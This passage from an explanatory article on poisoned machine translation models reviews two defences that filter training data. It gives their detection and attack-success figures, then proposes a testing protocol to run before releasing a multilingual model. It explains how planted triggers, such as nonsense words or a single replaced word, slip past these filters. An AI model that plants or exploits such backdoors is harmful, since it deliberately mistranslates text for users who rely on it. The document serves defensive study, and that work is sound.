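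3. It removes words from the translated phrase, or swaps in a more common translation, and uses a language model to check whether the sentence becomes more fluent.
4. If the change helps in enough of the sampled sentences, the method removes every training example that contains the phrase pair.

They tested the method on translation from German and Czech to English, with several triggers for each kind of attack. The table shows five kinds of attack on German to English. In two of them, the trigger was a nonsense word added to the source.

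| Planted change | Altered examples found | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word inserted | 78.1% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| Longer phrase inserted | 49.2% | 83.0% | 41.3% |
| One word inserted, nonsense trigger | 60.0% | 46.2% | 27.7% |
| Longer phrase inserted, nonsense trigger | 99.7% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| One word replaced | 11.5% | 57.9% | 40.5% |

The averages hide the fact that the method stopped some attacks almost completely and had little effect on others. With the longer inserted phrases, it missed the attacks on two triggers, one about vaccines and one about immigrants, while the success rate of the others fell to around zero. For Czech, it found only 2.0% of the examples with a longer phrase, and that attack remained about as successful as before.

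Replaced words are hard to find because they leave a fluent sentence. "We must stop immigrants" reads as well as "We must help immigrants", so the language model has no basis for scoring the original higher. When words were replaced, about 19 of every 20 German examples that the method flagged were harmless. Removing a few hundred harmless examples did little damage, and BLEU stayed within 0.3 points in every experiment, so it did not show whether the defence had worked.

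The method also needs a good language model for the target language and accurate word alignment. Both may be hard to get for a language such as Javanese, and Wang and colleagues tested only translation into English.

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares each translation in the training data with a small reference model's translation of the same source text. The method splits the training translation into short sentences and uses SacreBLEU to calculate BLEU's two-word precision for each one. This is the share of the sentence's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the reference model's output. If any sentence scores below 10%, the method flags the whole example as suspicious.

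Many harmless examples also fall below that level, because a good translation can use different words. The method therefore groups the suspicious examples by the words they contain. Copies of a planted sentence resemble each other and form tight groups, while harmless translations have little in common. The method keeps the loosest group and discards the rest.

On two sets of Chinese and English translations, the method found 96.2% to 99.8% of the altered examples in the main experiments and flagged almost no harmless ones. The attack success rate fell from 80–92% to zero. The attacks used rare words, combinations of words or a particular sentence structure as triggers, and altered 1% to 5% of the data. In a smaller set of 10,000 examples, with rare-word triggers and 1% altered, the method found only 65.4% of the altered examples. On data with no altered examples, it wrongly discarded 4.7%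 of one translation set and 0.04% of the other.

These high rates depend on the attacker adding the same conspicuous sentence each time, such as "Get out of my way!" A single replaced word would break only two word pairs in a sentence, so the score would usually stay above 10%. Chen and colleagues did not test such an attack, or attacks that use very small amounts of poison, though earlier attacks on translation models succeeded by poisoning as little as 0.02% of the training data.

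### What a clean result rules out

A targeted test set finds only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A set about negation does not test how a system translates politicians' names, and even a set about politicians may leave out the one name that acts as a trigger. Training-data filters have a similar limit, since each checks for signs that its designers expected an attack to leave.

Even for the behaviour under test, a perfect result leaves some doubt. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for studies in which no harm appeared. If no failures occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule follows from asking which failure rate p would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

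(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that translates 100 negated sentences correctly could still get up to about 3% of such sentences wrong. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a developer would need 3,000 sentences without a failure. The test sentences must also resemble those users will send, and they must vary, because copies of one sentence with different names are hardly independent tests of negation.

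Automatic searches can find some problems that nobody anticipated. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite a source text repeatedly, usually for ten rounds, each time using the translation of the previous version. They then use an automatic metric to pick the version with the worst translation. For 100 original English texts, this lowered the average estimated quality of Google Translate's output from 85.6 to 67.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the language model wrote texts from scratch, estimated quality fell to 45.1, but the texts were much less natural.

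Such a search suits general weaknesses, where each rewrite can make the translation a little worse. With a planted behaviour, translations don't gradually worsen as the input gets closer to the trigger. The model that translated "help refugees" as "stop refugees" handled similar phrases correctly, so a search would have found the exact phrase only by luck. The metric used to pick the worst translation might also fail to detect the change.

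### A protocol for 30 language pairs

Suppose a model translates between six languages, which makes 30 pairs, and a developer is about to replace it with a new version. The checks could run as follows.

1. **Before training:** Screen any new training data in all 30 pairs, because poison in one pair can affect another. If the new version is only a compressed copy, skip this step.
2. **Scores:** Translate 1,000 FLORES sentences in each pair with both versions. Report the change in every pair, the largest fall, the spread and the average. Test each pair at the 5% level and repeat the test on another 1,000 sentences for those that fail.
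3. **Automatic counts:** Among the 30,000 new translations, count empty outputs, extreme lengths and wrong languages for each pair, and compare the counts with the old version's.
4. **Reading:** Sort each pair by change in chrF and read the 20 largest falls. This makes 600 sentences, or 100 for each target language. Also read the list of words that one version uses far more often than the other.
5. **Targeted tests:** Write 100 sentences for each of five phenomena (names, numbers, negation, gender and political terms) and translate them in every pair. With one rule each, this gives 15,000 checks per version. At the cost that Zouhar and colleagues report for their benchmark, about a dollar per 1,000 checks, the verifier would cost about $15.

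The developer should choose the sentences and thresholds before seeing any results, and hold back the release if a fall persists in the second test or a reader confirms a serious new error. If a pair passes all 100 negation sentences, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Combining 30 such pairs gives 3,000 passes and an apparent limit of 0.1%, but that limit is again for the average over pairs, and the pairs all use the same 100 sentences.

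The poisoned six-language models from 2024 show what each step could find. In the third variant trained from scratch, the scores in step 2 would reveal the fall in Malay to Javanese. Only a targeted test, a reader or the word list could find the fault in Indonesian to English, because its score did not fall. The attack had a success rate of 19.9%, so 14 test sentences with the trigger would give a 96% chance of at least one failure. The developer's 500 sentences would all pass if none of them included the trigger.

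The first variant would be harder to catch, because no language pair's score changed by more than half a point. The attack succeeded 13.8% of the time for Indonesian to English, so a developer would need to test 21 sentences containing the trigger for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Without such sentences, the developer's best chance of finding the attack would be to search the training data for Malay to Javanese, where the attackers had put the altered examples. In the third variant, the fall in the Malay to Javanese score would point to the same data, so the developer should search it before retraining that pair to restore its score.
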